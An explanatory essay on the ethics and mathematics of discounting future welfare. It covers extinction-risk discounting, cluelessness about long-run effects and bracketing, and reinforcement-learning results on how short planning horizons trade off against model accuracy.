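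Sozou allowed for every possible hazard instead of just two. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the argument, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a general form of it. They treat time as continuous, so a process with hazard λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of surviving to time t. The planner's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative:

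p(λ) = β^α × λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

The number α sets the shape of the curve, and α/β is the average hazard. Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the overall chance of survival, S(t), the planner averages e^(−λt) over all the possible hazards:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) p(λ) dλ = [β^α / Γ(α)] × ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)λ) dλ

Because the gamma probabilities add up to 1 for any positive β, the integral of λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) must equal Γ(α)/β^α. The last integral has the same form with β + t in place of β, so it equals Γ(α)/(β+t)^α. The constants cancel, leaving

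S(t) = β^α / (β+t)^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

Setting α to 1 and β to 50 gives 1/(1+0.02t), the hyperbolic weights in the table. The average hazard for a planner who has survived to time t is α/(β+t), which is also the discount rate these weights imply at that time.

Schultheis and colleagues also prove that the expected total can be infinite if α is 1 or less. For example, if each step yields one unit of welfare and the weights are 1/(1+0.02t), the process is certain to end, but its average length is infinite. This is because the planner can't rule out hazards very close to zero, which would allow futures long enough to dominate the average.

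A planner with these beliefs doesn't make the reversals that people usually associate with hyperbolic discounting. In the earlier example, a planner intended to wait for 101.5 units at step 51 but took 100 units when step 50 arrived. A planner allowing for an unknown hazard would still wait, because surviving fifty steps lowers its estimate of the hazard to about 1 percent, the same rate it used between those two steps when it made the plan.

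Dasgupta and Maskin therefore reject Sozou's model as an explanation of why people change their minds. They use an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they want to postpone it. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite. If Congress hasn't repealed the tax laws by the end of March, the task looks less likely to go away, so people should be even more determined to do it early.

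Their prediction holds only if the two tasks could disappear separately, so that the fact that both remain is stronger evidence of a low hazard. If a single event would cancel both, people's preference shouldn't change. Either way, an unknown hazard doesn't justify restarting the same hyperbolic curve at every step, because that ignores what surviving so far reveals about the hazard.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird could instead wait by a more distant blackberry bush, where the fruit is more nourishing but ripens later. The bush is attractive partly because the blackberries may ripen early. As time passes and they don't, it becomes less attractive, and the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries. Switching is then a sensible response to what the bird has seen, though an observer might mistake it for impatience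 and an inability to stick to a plan.

### Discounting only for extinction

Stern's review of the economics of climate change makes the best-known ethical use of the equivalence. It sets δ at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the risk of extinction, not to reflect pure time preference. According to the review, the only sound ethical reason to value later generations' welfare less is that the world or those generations may not exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues, who include Stern, trace the idea to Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty and find the first clear statement of the rule in a 1967 paper by the economist James Mirrlees.

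If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving for a century, and a benefit in 500 years has 0.61 times the weight of the same benefit today. This risk doesn't justify a fifty-year cutoff, since 95 percent of the total weight falls after year 50. A cutoff with the same total weight would come after 1,000 years. Even matching the total weight of a fifty-year cutoff would require a risk of 2 percent a year, which would give humanity a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

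Chichilnisky and colleagues derive the rule formally, using an argument that one of them, Peter Hammond, had planned to write up with Arrow. They consider everyone who might ever live and treat each person's existence as a lottery. A potential member of generation t lives, with some level of welfare, if humanity survives until then. Otherwise the person never exists, which counts as zero. They calculate the chance of survival by multiplying the chances of getting through each period up to t, so the hazard can differ from one period to the next.

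Adding up the expected welfare of all these possible people weights each generation by its chance of existing. Everyone who does exist counts equally, so a larger generation counts for more in total. If a population of 1 billion grows by 1 percent a year and the extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the expected number of people alive rises to about 2.4 billion in a century.

The derivation also answers Arrow's argument that nobody can consistently treat an endless series of generations equally. If each person's welfare lies between fixed limits and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, then expected total welfare is finite, and the planner can compare options without pure time preference. Chichilnisky and colleagues think the population condition is obviously met if population stabilises and some chance of extinction remains, however small. That is true if the yearly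 hazard stays above some fixed positive level, but the condition can fail if the hazard falls towards zero. For example, with a steady population and a 1/(1+0.02t) chance of surviving to year t, the expected number of people is infinite.

Extinction discounting does less to answer Arrow's other complaint, about the sacrifices that equal treatment demands. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest it may help, but under Arrow's savings formula it helps very little at Stern's rate. If capital earns 4 percent and η is 1.5, a δ of 0.1 percent lowers the share of income a community must save from about 67 percent to 65 percent.

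Stern's weights also depend on knowing the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that the planner is unsure of the hazard but puts its average at 0.1 percent, and that the chance of surviving t years follows the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+0.001t). The chance of surviving a century is then about 91 percent, almost the same as under the constant hazard, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to 1 in 11. Estimates for the next century therefore can't be used to tell which curve is right, although the choice changes the weight given to people living 10,000 years from now by a factor of about 2,000.

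Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics in 2001 to argue that the discount rates for public investment should decline over time. Suppose a government thinks the right yearly rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A pound in 200 years is worth about 14 pence today at the lower rate and almost nothing at the higher one, so the average is 7 pence. The constant rate that would give 7 pence is 1.35 percent, well below the 3 percent average of the two rates. Over a single year, the equivalent rate is 2.96 percent.

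Weitzman's argument for a declining discount rate depends on uncertainty about the rate itself. A government may be unsure how quickly people will grow richer or how much capital will earn. The argument would apply even if extinction were impossible, so a government's use of declining rates is not evidence that it doubts later generations will survive or that it cares less about them.

### A discount rate made of probabilities

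Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, argues that risks other than extinction can also justify discounting. A planner usually compares policies using a model that leaves out many events. Mintz-Woo thinks the planner may discount for the chance of such an event if the choice of policy affects neither how likely the event is nor how good things are after it happens.

Suppose that humanity has a 0.9 probability of surviving to year 100, and that a flood barrier will give people 10 extra units of welfare in that year if it does. Let U be their welfare without the barrier and X be the value of a world in which humanity is extinct. The expected value is 0.9 × (U + 10) + 0.1 × X with the barrier and 0.9 × U + 0.1 × X without it. The difference is 9 units, whatever X is. The planner can therefore ignore X and multiply the barrier's benefit by 0.9.

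The example shows that the planner needn't assume that a world without people has zero value. Mintz-Woo sees avoiding this assumption as the main practical advantage of discounting, because philosophers disagree about how to value extinction and some think it has no definite value. Extinction matters here only because no climate policy could do any more good afterwards.

The same reasoning covers some futures in which people survive. Mintz-Woo considers one case in which everyone leaves Earth and another in which people live under domes or otherwise escape the effects of the climate. Today's climate policies would make no difference to them in either case. Mintz-Woo puts the chance of each by 2100 at about 1 percent, so each adds 0.01 percentage points a year to the discount rate. With Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction, the total is 0.12 percent. This rate applies only to climate policy.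 A planner deciding how to store nuclear waste on another planet couldn't discount the settlers' welfare on the grounds that they had left Earth.

Mintz-Woo offers these numbers tentatively, and the extinction range contains an error. It runs from 0.05 to 0.42 percent a year, which is meant to match a 5 to 50 percent chance of extinction by 2100. But a hazard of 0.42 percent a year gives only a 34 percent chance over a whole century. A 50 percent chance over a century would require about 0.69 percent a year.

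Parfit complains that discounting for time misdescribes a concern about probability. Mintz-Woo replies that a discount rate doesn't express anyone's moral view. A bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads is worth £5 before the toss, even though the £10, if won, would be worth as much as any other £10. Similarly, a planner can give a future person's welfare a low weight today while believing that it will matter fully if the person exists.

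The reply succeeds if everyone who uses the rate knows what it stands for. In practice, people lose track. Greaves's table, for example, lists the Treasury's combined rate as pure time preference. Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, an earlier version of the same case, stresses that the size of a rate and the reason for it are separate matters. That is a good reason to publish both, since people who are given only the number can't tell when to revise it.

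The philosopher John Broome would avoid the problem by listing the possible futures, estimating the probability and value of each, and adding up the results. His method makes clear which risks the planner has considered, and it can handle risks that don't meet Mintz-Woo's two conditions. Mintz-Woo accepts that both methods should give the same answer when the conditions hold, but argues that discounting is simpler because it avoids putting a value on extinction. Broome's method can avoid that too, since the full calculation in the flood example included X but could be done without knowing its value. Discounting still saves work when an event could happen on many possible dates, because a single rate can replace a separate scenario for each date.

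Broome also objects that discounting makes the value of an event depend on when someone judges it. People living before Caesar's wars would have discounted the world wars much more steeply, and might have concluded that Caesar's wars were worse. That seems absurd to us, because the world wars killed far more people. Mintz-Woo answers that people before Caesar didn't know whether the world wars would happen, whereas we know they did.

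This answer works only for a discount based on risk. At 0.1 percent a year, an event 2,000 years later has a weight of about 0.14, so people before Caesar would have needed to expect more than seven times as many deaths to rank the later wars as worse. If they had learned that both the earlier and later wars were certain, they would have had to drop the discount and compare the deaths directly. A planner with pure time preference would still discount the later deaths, and Broome's objection would apply in full.

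Unlike Mintz-Woo, Simon Caney rejects discounting even for risk. He would assess a threat from climate change the same way whether its probability is 100 or 85 percent. That may be a reasonable way to stop governments from using doubt as an excuse. But suppose a flood is certain to destroy one town and has an 85 percent chance of destroying another of equal size, and the government can protect only one. Taken literally, Caney's rule gives the government no reason to prefer the town in greater danger.

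None of this supports a cutoff. Mintz-Woo's rate gives a benefit in year 51 a weight of about 0.94, and the conditions would justify a weight of zero only if some event were certain to make every policy irrelevant by then. Mintz-Woo also calls it arbitrary to suppose there is a particular date beyond which we know nothing.

### Where the equivalence fails

A planner who uses a single discount factor treats the hazard as the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this may be inaccurate if the process is more likely to end in some states or after some actions.

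Suppose the next fifty years are equally likely to be calm or dangerous. In a calm period, humanity is sure to survive. In a dangerous one, it has a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, so its chance of reaching year 50 is only 0.077. The average chance of survival is 0.54. Suppose also that two projects could each yield 10 units of welfare in year 50, but one works only if the period has been calm and the other only if it has been dangerous. Each has an even chance of facing the right conditions, so a planner who multiplies 10 by 0.5 and then by 0.54 values both at 2.7 units. The true expected values are 5 units for the first and 0.4 for the second.

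The planner made this mistake by averaging the risk separately from the benefit. No single list of weights can correct it, because the right weight for year 50 is 1 for the first project and 0.077 for the second. Varying the hazard from year to year would be enough if the danger depended only on the date, but it doesn't help here.

Even an event that no policy can prevent may not meet Mintz-Woo's conditions. Suppose a plague could strike for reasons unrelated to the climate. If climate policy affects how many people are alive when the plague strikes, it also affects how many it can kill. The harm from the plague then depends on the policy, even though its probability is the same under every policy, so the planner can't account for it with a discount rate.

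The most serious failure occurs when the action changes the hazard, as an asteroid defence programme would. Suppose humanity has one unit of welfare per step and faces a hazard of 2 percent per step, so its expected total welfare is 50. A safety programme would use up a tenth of the welfare at every step but halve the hazard to 1 percent. Humanity would then last 100 steps on average, and the expected total would rise to 0.9 × 100 = 90. A planner who keeps using the old discount factor of 0.98 calculates 0.9 × 50 = 45 and rejects the programme.

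A planner with a cutoff makes the same mistake in a more extreme form. It can defend a cutoff at step 50 as a forecast only if it believes that everything will end then, whatever anyone does. A planner that believes this will never give up anything to help humanity survive beyond that step.

Chichilnisky and colleagues acknowledge that human choices may affect when humanity becomes extinct. Their weighted sum can allow for this if the planner recalculates the survival chances for each option, but the planner then has to decide how bad extinction is. In the flood example, the value of extinction cancelled out because both options carried the same risk. If the barrier also lowered the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.05, the planner would have to compare U and X, and so decide how much it matters whether future people exist. Counting non-existence as zero is one answer, but it needs its own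 moral defence.

The planner can also count the same risk twice. Suppose engineers estimate that a sea wall will prevent 100 units of harm in year 50 if the town is still there, and that there is a 2 percent chance each year that people will abandon the town. They multiply the 100 units by the town's chance of surviving until then and report an expected benefit of 36 units. If an accountant then discounts the 36 units at 2 percent a year "for risk", the benefit falls to 13, as if the hazard were almost 4 percent a year. Mintz-Woo warns against this mistake, but believes that the climate models in use leave out such events, so discounting for them does not count them twice.

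Adding a cutoff to a forecast that already includes the risk has a similar effect. If the hazard is 2 percent per step and each step reached adds one unit of welfare, a cutoff at step 50 removes about 18 of the 50 expected units.

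## Ignorance about later effects

A hazard rate lowers the weight of a later benefit because the benefit may never arrive. People who defend planning horizons often argue instead that nobody can tell what an action will do a century from now.

Suppose people are sure to be living in a village in year 60, and engineers think a drainage scheme is equally likely to give them 5 or 15 units of welfare that year. The expected benefit is 10 units, the same as if the engineers were certain of 10. It is also 10 if the scheme is equally likely to yield 30 units or to do 10 units of harm. Not knowing the size of an effect, or even whether it will be good or bad, doesn't by itself lower its expected value, so a planner who halves the benefit only because the forecast is vague has made a mistake.

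### When the tail can't change the choice

Vague forecasts can still make a cutoff harmless, if they leave the tail unable to change the decision. Let D be the expected welfare from action A minus the expected welfare from action B, counting only the steps before T, and let F be the same difference for the tail. A planner with a cutoff compares the actions by D alone. A planner who counts every step fully compares them by D + F. If D is positive, both prefer A exactly when

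F > −D

The tail may therefore favour A by any amount, or favour B by less than D. With more than two actions, the condition must hold between the action that looks best before T and each other action.

For example, a town is choosing between two ways of treating its water. Treatment A is better by 10 units over the first fifty years. The table shows three possibilities for the 400 years after that.

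| Difference between A and B in the tail | D | F | Better choice | Chance that A turns out better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | A | 100% |
| 3 units in favour of A or B each year, with even chances | 10 | 0 | A | 56% |
| The same, plus a known cost of 0.05 units a year from A | 10 | −20 | B | 44% |

In the second row, the random differences will add up to about 48 units on average, in one direction or the other. That is far more than 10, so the tail will probably matter more than the first fifty years. But the town has no reason to expect the tail to favour B, so a cutoff at year 50 still gives the right answer. In the third row, A leaves a residue that does a little harm every year, which reverses the choice even though the harm is only a sixtieth of the yearly fluctuation.

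The town can predict the outcome almost equally well in the last two rows. A small bias matters more as the tail gets longer, because its total effect grows in proportion to the number of years, while the random total grows only with the square root. Over 40,000 years, the residue would add up to a loss of 2,000 units, while the random total would average about 480 units in size.

### Ripples on a pond

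Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, recognised that every comparison of actions relies on a condition like this. An action may change the universe forever, but nobody would base a choice on a forecast of more than a few centuries. People usually think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good over a few years, months or days. Moore called the assumption that later effects won't generally reverse that balance a "large postulate" and denied that ignorance could justify it. If we know nothing about the far future, he argued, we can't say that the action with better near-term results is even probably right.

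Moore suggested why the assumption might be true. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever action we choose. An action's immediate effects are conspicuous changes in a small area, while its remote effects are slight changes across a wide one. Most things of great value or harm are of the conspicuous kind. He thought somebody might prove the assumption by studying how effects fade. He offered no proof himself, and in the next section of the chapter he assumed that the action with better foreseeable effects is generally better in total.

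The usual image for this idea comes from J. J. C. Smart (1973), who compared remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond" after a stone has dropped in, in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. If effects fade like ripples, the condition is easy to meet. Suppose the difference between two actions, A and B, is 16 units in the first decade and its size halves every decade. If A is better throughout the first fifty years, it is ahead by 31 units, and all later differences add up to at most 1 unit in either direction.

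Smart saw that some effects don't fade. If Adam and Eve decide to remain childless, the human race ends. For ordinary parents, he argued that ecological forces will determine how many people are alive thousands of years from now. So if one couple has no remote descendants, other people will have more, and there is no reason to expect one family's descendants to be happier than another's. He admitted that he didn't know how to prove the postulate in general, but thought that without it, utilitarianism and any other moral theory that includes a duty to do good would be in serious trouble.

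Both philosophers made claims about how much an action affects the future, and neither gave later people less weight. A planner who relies on their arguments has to make an exception for effects that persist, such as poison from a buried container.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that the effects of even trivial actions do not fade like ripples. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost always changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child lives a different life and affects who meets whom, so the number of people whose identity depends on the original decision grows with each generation. Something one of them does is likely to matter more than the help the old lady received.

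Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, agrees that such effects amplify but draws a more radical conclusion. If the helper had gone to the pub instead, arriving a millisecond earlier or later might have led to a generation of saints or a generation of tyrants, so Hájek denies that there is any fact about how good the world would have been. This is a problem for anyone who compares what would actually have happened. D and F are differences in expected value, which depend on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and Hájek considers judging actions by probabilities as one possible repair.

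Greaves argues that we can't expect all these large later effects to cancel out. As in the town's second row, independent gains and losses partly offset each other, but their total tends to drift further from zero as they accumulate. Greaves concludes that taking every actual effect into account would reverse our near-term judgments about half the time.

### Ignorance that balances

In 2000, James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on such effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out his argument in steps. Many morally important actions affect who will exist, so their foreseeable results are a tiny part of their total results. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences. If consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether an important action is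 right, and we can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we can tell that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

One reply in the handout is to count only what an action causes in the everyday sense, in which another person's voluntary choice breaks the causal chain. This would exclude most of what remote descendants do, but a leak from a waste container would still count, whenever it happened. According to the handout, this reply may abandon the spirit of consequentialism, since our reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

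Another reply is that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, similarly argues that high stakes nobody can see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. It distinguishes what matters from what we can track, and maintains that unseen consequences still matter in principle. A planner can accept all of this and still keep a cutoff, provided that the unseen consequences balance out.

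Greaves explains why later effects often cancel out in expectation. Helping the old lady could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every such story, it is equally plausible that not helping her leads to the dictator. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they contribute nothing to the expected difference. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In such cases F is zero, however large the actual difference turns out to be.

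Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, we could give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, but we could also list ten colours and give "red" a probability of one tenth.

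Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks some limited version must be right. We give heads a probability of one half when we know nothing about a coin, and people interpreting medical trials usually start from a similar assumption. The old lady's case resembles the coin more than the book, since each story has an exact counterpart. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and harder cases fails, which would make cluelessness a wider problem. Greaves admits that nobody has yet formulated the right restriction, so the argument depends on our ability to recognise balanced cases.

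### Reasons that point both ways

In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, and other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse. These possibilities are not symmetric, and it is unclear how to weigh the reasons.

The main example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Evaluators estimate its benefits mainly from the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. Saving a child also affects population size, because the child may later have children and parents may have fewer babies when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding might also make governments less likely to provide good health care. These arguments don't come in matching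 pairs, so uncertainty about them is no reason to treat them as evenly balanced.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on a simplified version of the choice. A donor can buy nets, which give one child 10 units of welfare, or pay for a treat worth 1 unit to a critically ill child. Future generations get 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If the donor pays for the treat, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If the donor buys nets, suppose it could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. (The original range starts at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better than the treat for future generations, so there would be no doubt about the direction of the effect.)

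The treat has an expected total of 6 units, while the total for the nets ranges from 45 units to −60. Before the cutoff, the nets are 9 units ahead, and in the tail the difference ranges from 30 units in their favour to 75 against. The condition for ignoring the tail therefore holds only if the probability that resources run out is below 0.36. The donor has no good reason to prefer a figure below 0.36 to one above it. Taking the middle of the probability range, 0.45, wouldn't justify the cutoff either, because the treat would then be 13.5 units ahead.

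A planner in this position can't defend a cutoff by saying that the effects after it are too uncertain to matter, because that uncertainty leaves it unclear which option is better overall, as Moore said it would. Greaves suspects that people may exaggerate the difficulty, since choosing a degree course, taking a job or having children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people decide without much distress. But being able to decide doesn't make the near-term effects a reliable guide to the total.

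Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, seek an answer in the difference between making the best choice and choosing sensibly. They want to explain how people can avoid paralysis without investigating the distant effects of everything they do. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, that ignores long-term effects can be a rational procedure, depending on the features of the decision. A donor might sensibly compare only the two children, just as a shopper can sensibly buy bread without considering its effects centuries from now. This defends ignoring the tail only as a shortcut, and the same rule could be unreasonable for an engineer choosing a container for waste.

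### Bracketing what nobody can assess

Kollin and colleagues think the donor should choose the nets, not just that she may. They propose bracketing, which means leaving out the people for whom we are clueless about which option is better. We represent our uncertainty with a set of probabilities, such as the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If one option is at least as good for a group under every probability in the set, we can rank the options for that group. If the ranking depends on which probability we use, we are clueless about that group. The nets are better for the child at risk of malaria and the treat is better for the ill child, but we are clueless about future generations. The donor therefore leaves future generations out and compares the 10 units from the nets with the 1 from the treat.

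Bracketing can be bottom-up or top-down. In bottom-up bracketing, the planner considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unsettled, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the planner looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is settled, and follows those comparisons if they don't conflict.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can give different answers. Suppose a river will move towards either an eastern or a western village in eighty years, and nobody can estimate the chances. A council can build a levee, which would give 10 units to the village that the river approaches, or a canal, which would give 20 units to the village that it leaves behind. The levee would also give present residents 1 unit. The canal is better in total, 20 units to 11, whichever way the river moves, but we don't know which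 project would be better for either village on its own. A bottom-up planner therefore leaves out both villages and builds the levee for the 1 unit it gives present residents. A top-down planner considers the villages together, can tell that the canal is better, and builds it. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

The canal example also shows that top-down bracketing is not a time cutoff. The canal's benefits are eighty years away and nobody knows who will receive them, but they count in full because their total is known. Kollin and colleagues similarly distinguish their proposal from pure time preference by noting that we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. If a planner has no idea how a new tax will affect next year's election but knows that a container will leak in year 300, bracketing would leave out the effect on the election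 and count the leak.

Assigning a weight to each date cannot reproduce bracketing, because whether a group counts depends on which two options the planner is comparing. Suppose plans A, B and C give people now 2, 1 and 0 units, respectively. For people in year 80, plan A yields nothing, plan C yields 5 units, and plan B could reasonably yield anything from −10 to 20.

| Comparison | Does year 80 count? | Preferred plan |
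|---|---|---|
| A and B | No, B's effect is too unclear | A, by 2 units to 1 |
| B and C | No, B's effect is too unclear | B, by 1 unit to 0 |
| A and C | Yes, both effects are known | C, by 5 units to 2 |

The preferences run in a circle, whereas a planner with a cutoff at year 50 would always rank A first, B second and C third. Kollin and colleagues accept the circles. They say bracketing can guide choice without ranking how good the options are. To stop planners from trading their way round a circle and ending up worse off, they would first discard any sequence of choices that ordinary expected value rules out. They also say they aren't confident of having found the best version. Impartial Partially (2026) notes in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* that Kollin's co-author Anthony DiGiovanni had earlier been sympathetic to this kind of response but raised doubts about it.

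In practice, bracketing may often lead to the same choices as a cutoff. Kollin and colleagues expect it to favour near-term causes, because we are generally, though not always, more clueless about the far future. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that our uncertainty is wide enough to have this result. Kollin and colleagues reply that even when we know an outcome such as human extinction would be terrible, we may not know which actions make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. This dispute is about how much we know, so better evidence could change its outcome without anyone changing their view of what later people are worth.

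A cutoff date could still matter because of how the planner groups beneficiaries. Our actions affect who will exist, which makes it hard to compare options person by person. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing them by regions of space and time instead. If a planner treated everything after 2076 as a single region, general confusion about that region could keep a poisoning that the planner clearly foresees in 2077 from counting, which would bring back the cutoff. Kollin and colleagues call for a fine enough division, which would let the poisoned village count separately.

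### What a defence from ignorance commits a planner to

Suppose a council stops counting pollution at year 50 because its model of the local groundwater is unreliable after that. Scientists then produce a model that can follow pollution for 80 years. If ignorance was the council's real reason, it now has to count the pollution in years 50 to 79. If instead the old model proves reliable for only 30 years, the council has the same reason to doubt its figures for years 30 to 49 as it had for year 50.

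A planner who justifies a cutoff by ignorance of later effects has to revise it when it no longer matches the limits of the forecast. Neither a fixed nor a moving cutoff meets this requirement, because neither changes with what anyone learns, though either might happen to match those limits for a time.

Some effects can also be predicted much further ahead than others. Engineers may know how quickly a container will corrode and leak over three centuries, although nobody can predict the next decade's politics. If the village's welfare in year 300 depends on both, no single weight for that year can be right, because the leak should count fully, while the good and bad political possibilities should cancel out. The council therefore has to include the leak in its calculation even if it leaves out almost everything else in year 300. If it knows that the leak will poison the villagers and still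 gives them no weight, it can't cite ignorance as the reason.

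## Computer experiments with shortened planning

A council that stops counting effects at year 50 because it distrusts its later forecasts may hope to make better decisions, even for people who live after year 50. Nobody can rerun a town's history to check this, but researchers can run an equivalent test on computer programs in small artificial worlds. They let a program choose its actions by looking only a short way ahead, then judge the results over a longer period.

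### Planning with one factor and scoring with another

The artificial worlds are usually Markov decision processes. Each has a list of situations, called states, and a list of actions. Every action earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with some probability. A program that doesn't know these probabilities estimates them from experience, and the estimates make up its model of the world.

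*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that people often treat as one. The program uses a planning factor to choose its actions. The researchers use a scoring factor to add up the rewards it then receives in the real world, rather than in its model. The scoring factor is part of the problem and stays fixed, but the programmer can choose any planning factor that produces good scores. The planning loss is the gap between the best possible score and the program's score.

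A lower planning factor γ shortens the program's planning horizon. Some programs convert γ directly into a cutoff at about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose a program can collect 1 unit now, or instead move to a place where its model predicts an extra 0.02 units at every later step. With a planning factor of 0.99, the later gains are worth 0.02 × 0.99/0.01 = 1.98 units, so the program moves. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.18 units, so it takes the 1 unit. If the scoring factor is 0.99 and the prediction is right, the program that plans with 0.9 loses 0.98 units. If the prediction came from a few lucky observations and the new place is no better, the program that plans with 0.99 loses 1 unit. Whether short planning helps therefore depends on how accurate the program's model is.

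### What stopping early can cost

If the model is exact, a short plan can save computing time but can't improve the score. A simple calculation limits the damage. Suppose a program plans with the scoring factor γ but ignores everything from step T on, and every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. The ignored rewards are worth at most

γᵀ × Rmax + γᵀ⁺¹ × Rmax + … = γᵀ × Rmax/(1 − γ)

Let A be the best plan overall and B the plan that the program picks. Before step T, B does at least as well as A, or the program would not have picked B. From step T on, A's reward is at most the sum above, and B's is at least zero. Planning only to step T therefore loses at most γᵀ × Rmax/(1 − γ) in discounted reward.

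The highest conceivable score is Rmax/(1 − γ), so the cutoff puts at most a share γᵀ of it at risk.

| Scoring factor | Share at risk with a 50-step cutoff | Steps needed to cut the share to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 44 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 228 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 4,603 |
| 1 | 100% | No finite number |

With a scoring factor of 1, later rewards keep their full weight and their sum has no upper limit. If the world ends at a known step N, the loss from a cutoff at step T is at most (N − T) × Rmax. In the fishing village, which could earn up to 3 units a year for a century, a cutoff at year 50 could lose at most 150 units, and the actual loss was 50. The calculation is therefore reassuring only to a planner who already discounts, and someone who gives every generation equal weight can't use it to defend a cutoff.

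The limit also holds when the cutoff moves. Each time the program replans, it can keep the rest of its old plan and add one more step, which never earns less than zero. Its total so far plus the discounted value of its latest forecast is therefore never below its first forecast. Over time, discounting shrinks the value of the latest forecast towards zero, so the program must eventually collect at least what it first forecast. With a discount factor of 1, that value is never discounted, which is why Lattimore and Hutter's planner could wait for ever.

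A planner who doesn't discount needs some other assurance that a short horizon will lose little, and the structure of the problem may provide it. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the effective planning horizon as the point beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. For example, if every sensible plan leaves a battery empty tonight, tomorrow's electricity prices can't affect what it should do today. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look more generally for features of the rewards and probabilities that limit the loss when the model is accurate. Today's choice about a fish stock or a buried container has effects for decades, so the battery's short horizon would not suit either.

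David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a world with finitely many states and actions, the best plan stops changing once the discount factor is high enough. A planner with a discount factor above that critical value loses nothing by discounting. But the critical value depends on how long worthwhile benefits take to arrive. If the choice is between 1 unit now and 2 units later, it is 0.933 for a delay of 10 steps, 0.993 for 100 steps and 0.9993 for 1,000. Choosing a safe discount factor therefore requires knowing how long the slowest important benefit takes to arrive.

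### Why a short plan can score better

Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the planning loss for a program whose model comes from data. Let s be the scoring factor and p the planning factor, and suppose the program has observed the result of each action in each state n times. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

planning loss ≤ Rmax × (s − p)/[(1 − s)(1 − p)] + [2Rmax/(1 − p)²] × √[ln(2MK/ε)/(2n)]

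Here M is the number of state-action pairs, and K is the number of plans that could be best at planning factor p, depending on the unknown probabilities.

The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead. It equals Rmax × [1/(1 − s) − 1/(1 − p)], the largest reward times the difference between the total weights on the future under the scoring factor s and the planning factor p. With s = 0.99 and p = 0.9, it is 100 − 10 = 90 times the largest reward. It is zero when the two factors are equal.

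The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks as the data grow, but raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − p)² by 100. K also rises with p. At a planning factor of 0, the program takes the largest immediate reward, so only one plan can be best (barring ties). As p rises, more plans could be best, and none of the earlier ones are ruled out. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 plans, and at a high enough factor at least 256 of them could be best. A program with more candidates is more likely to overfit, which here means picking a plan that looks good only because of errors in the model.

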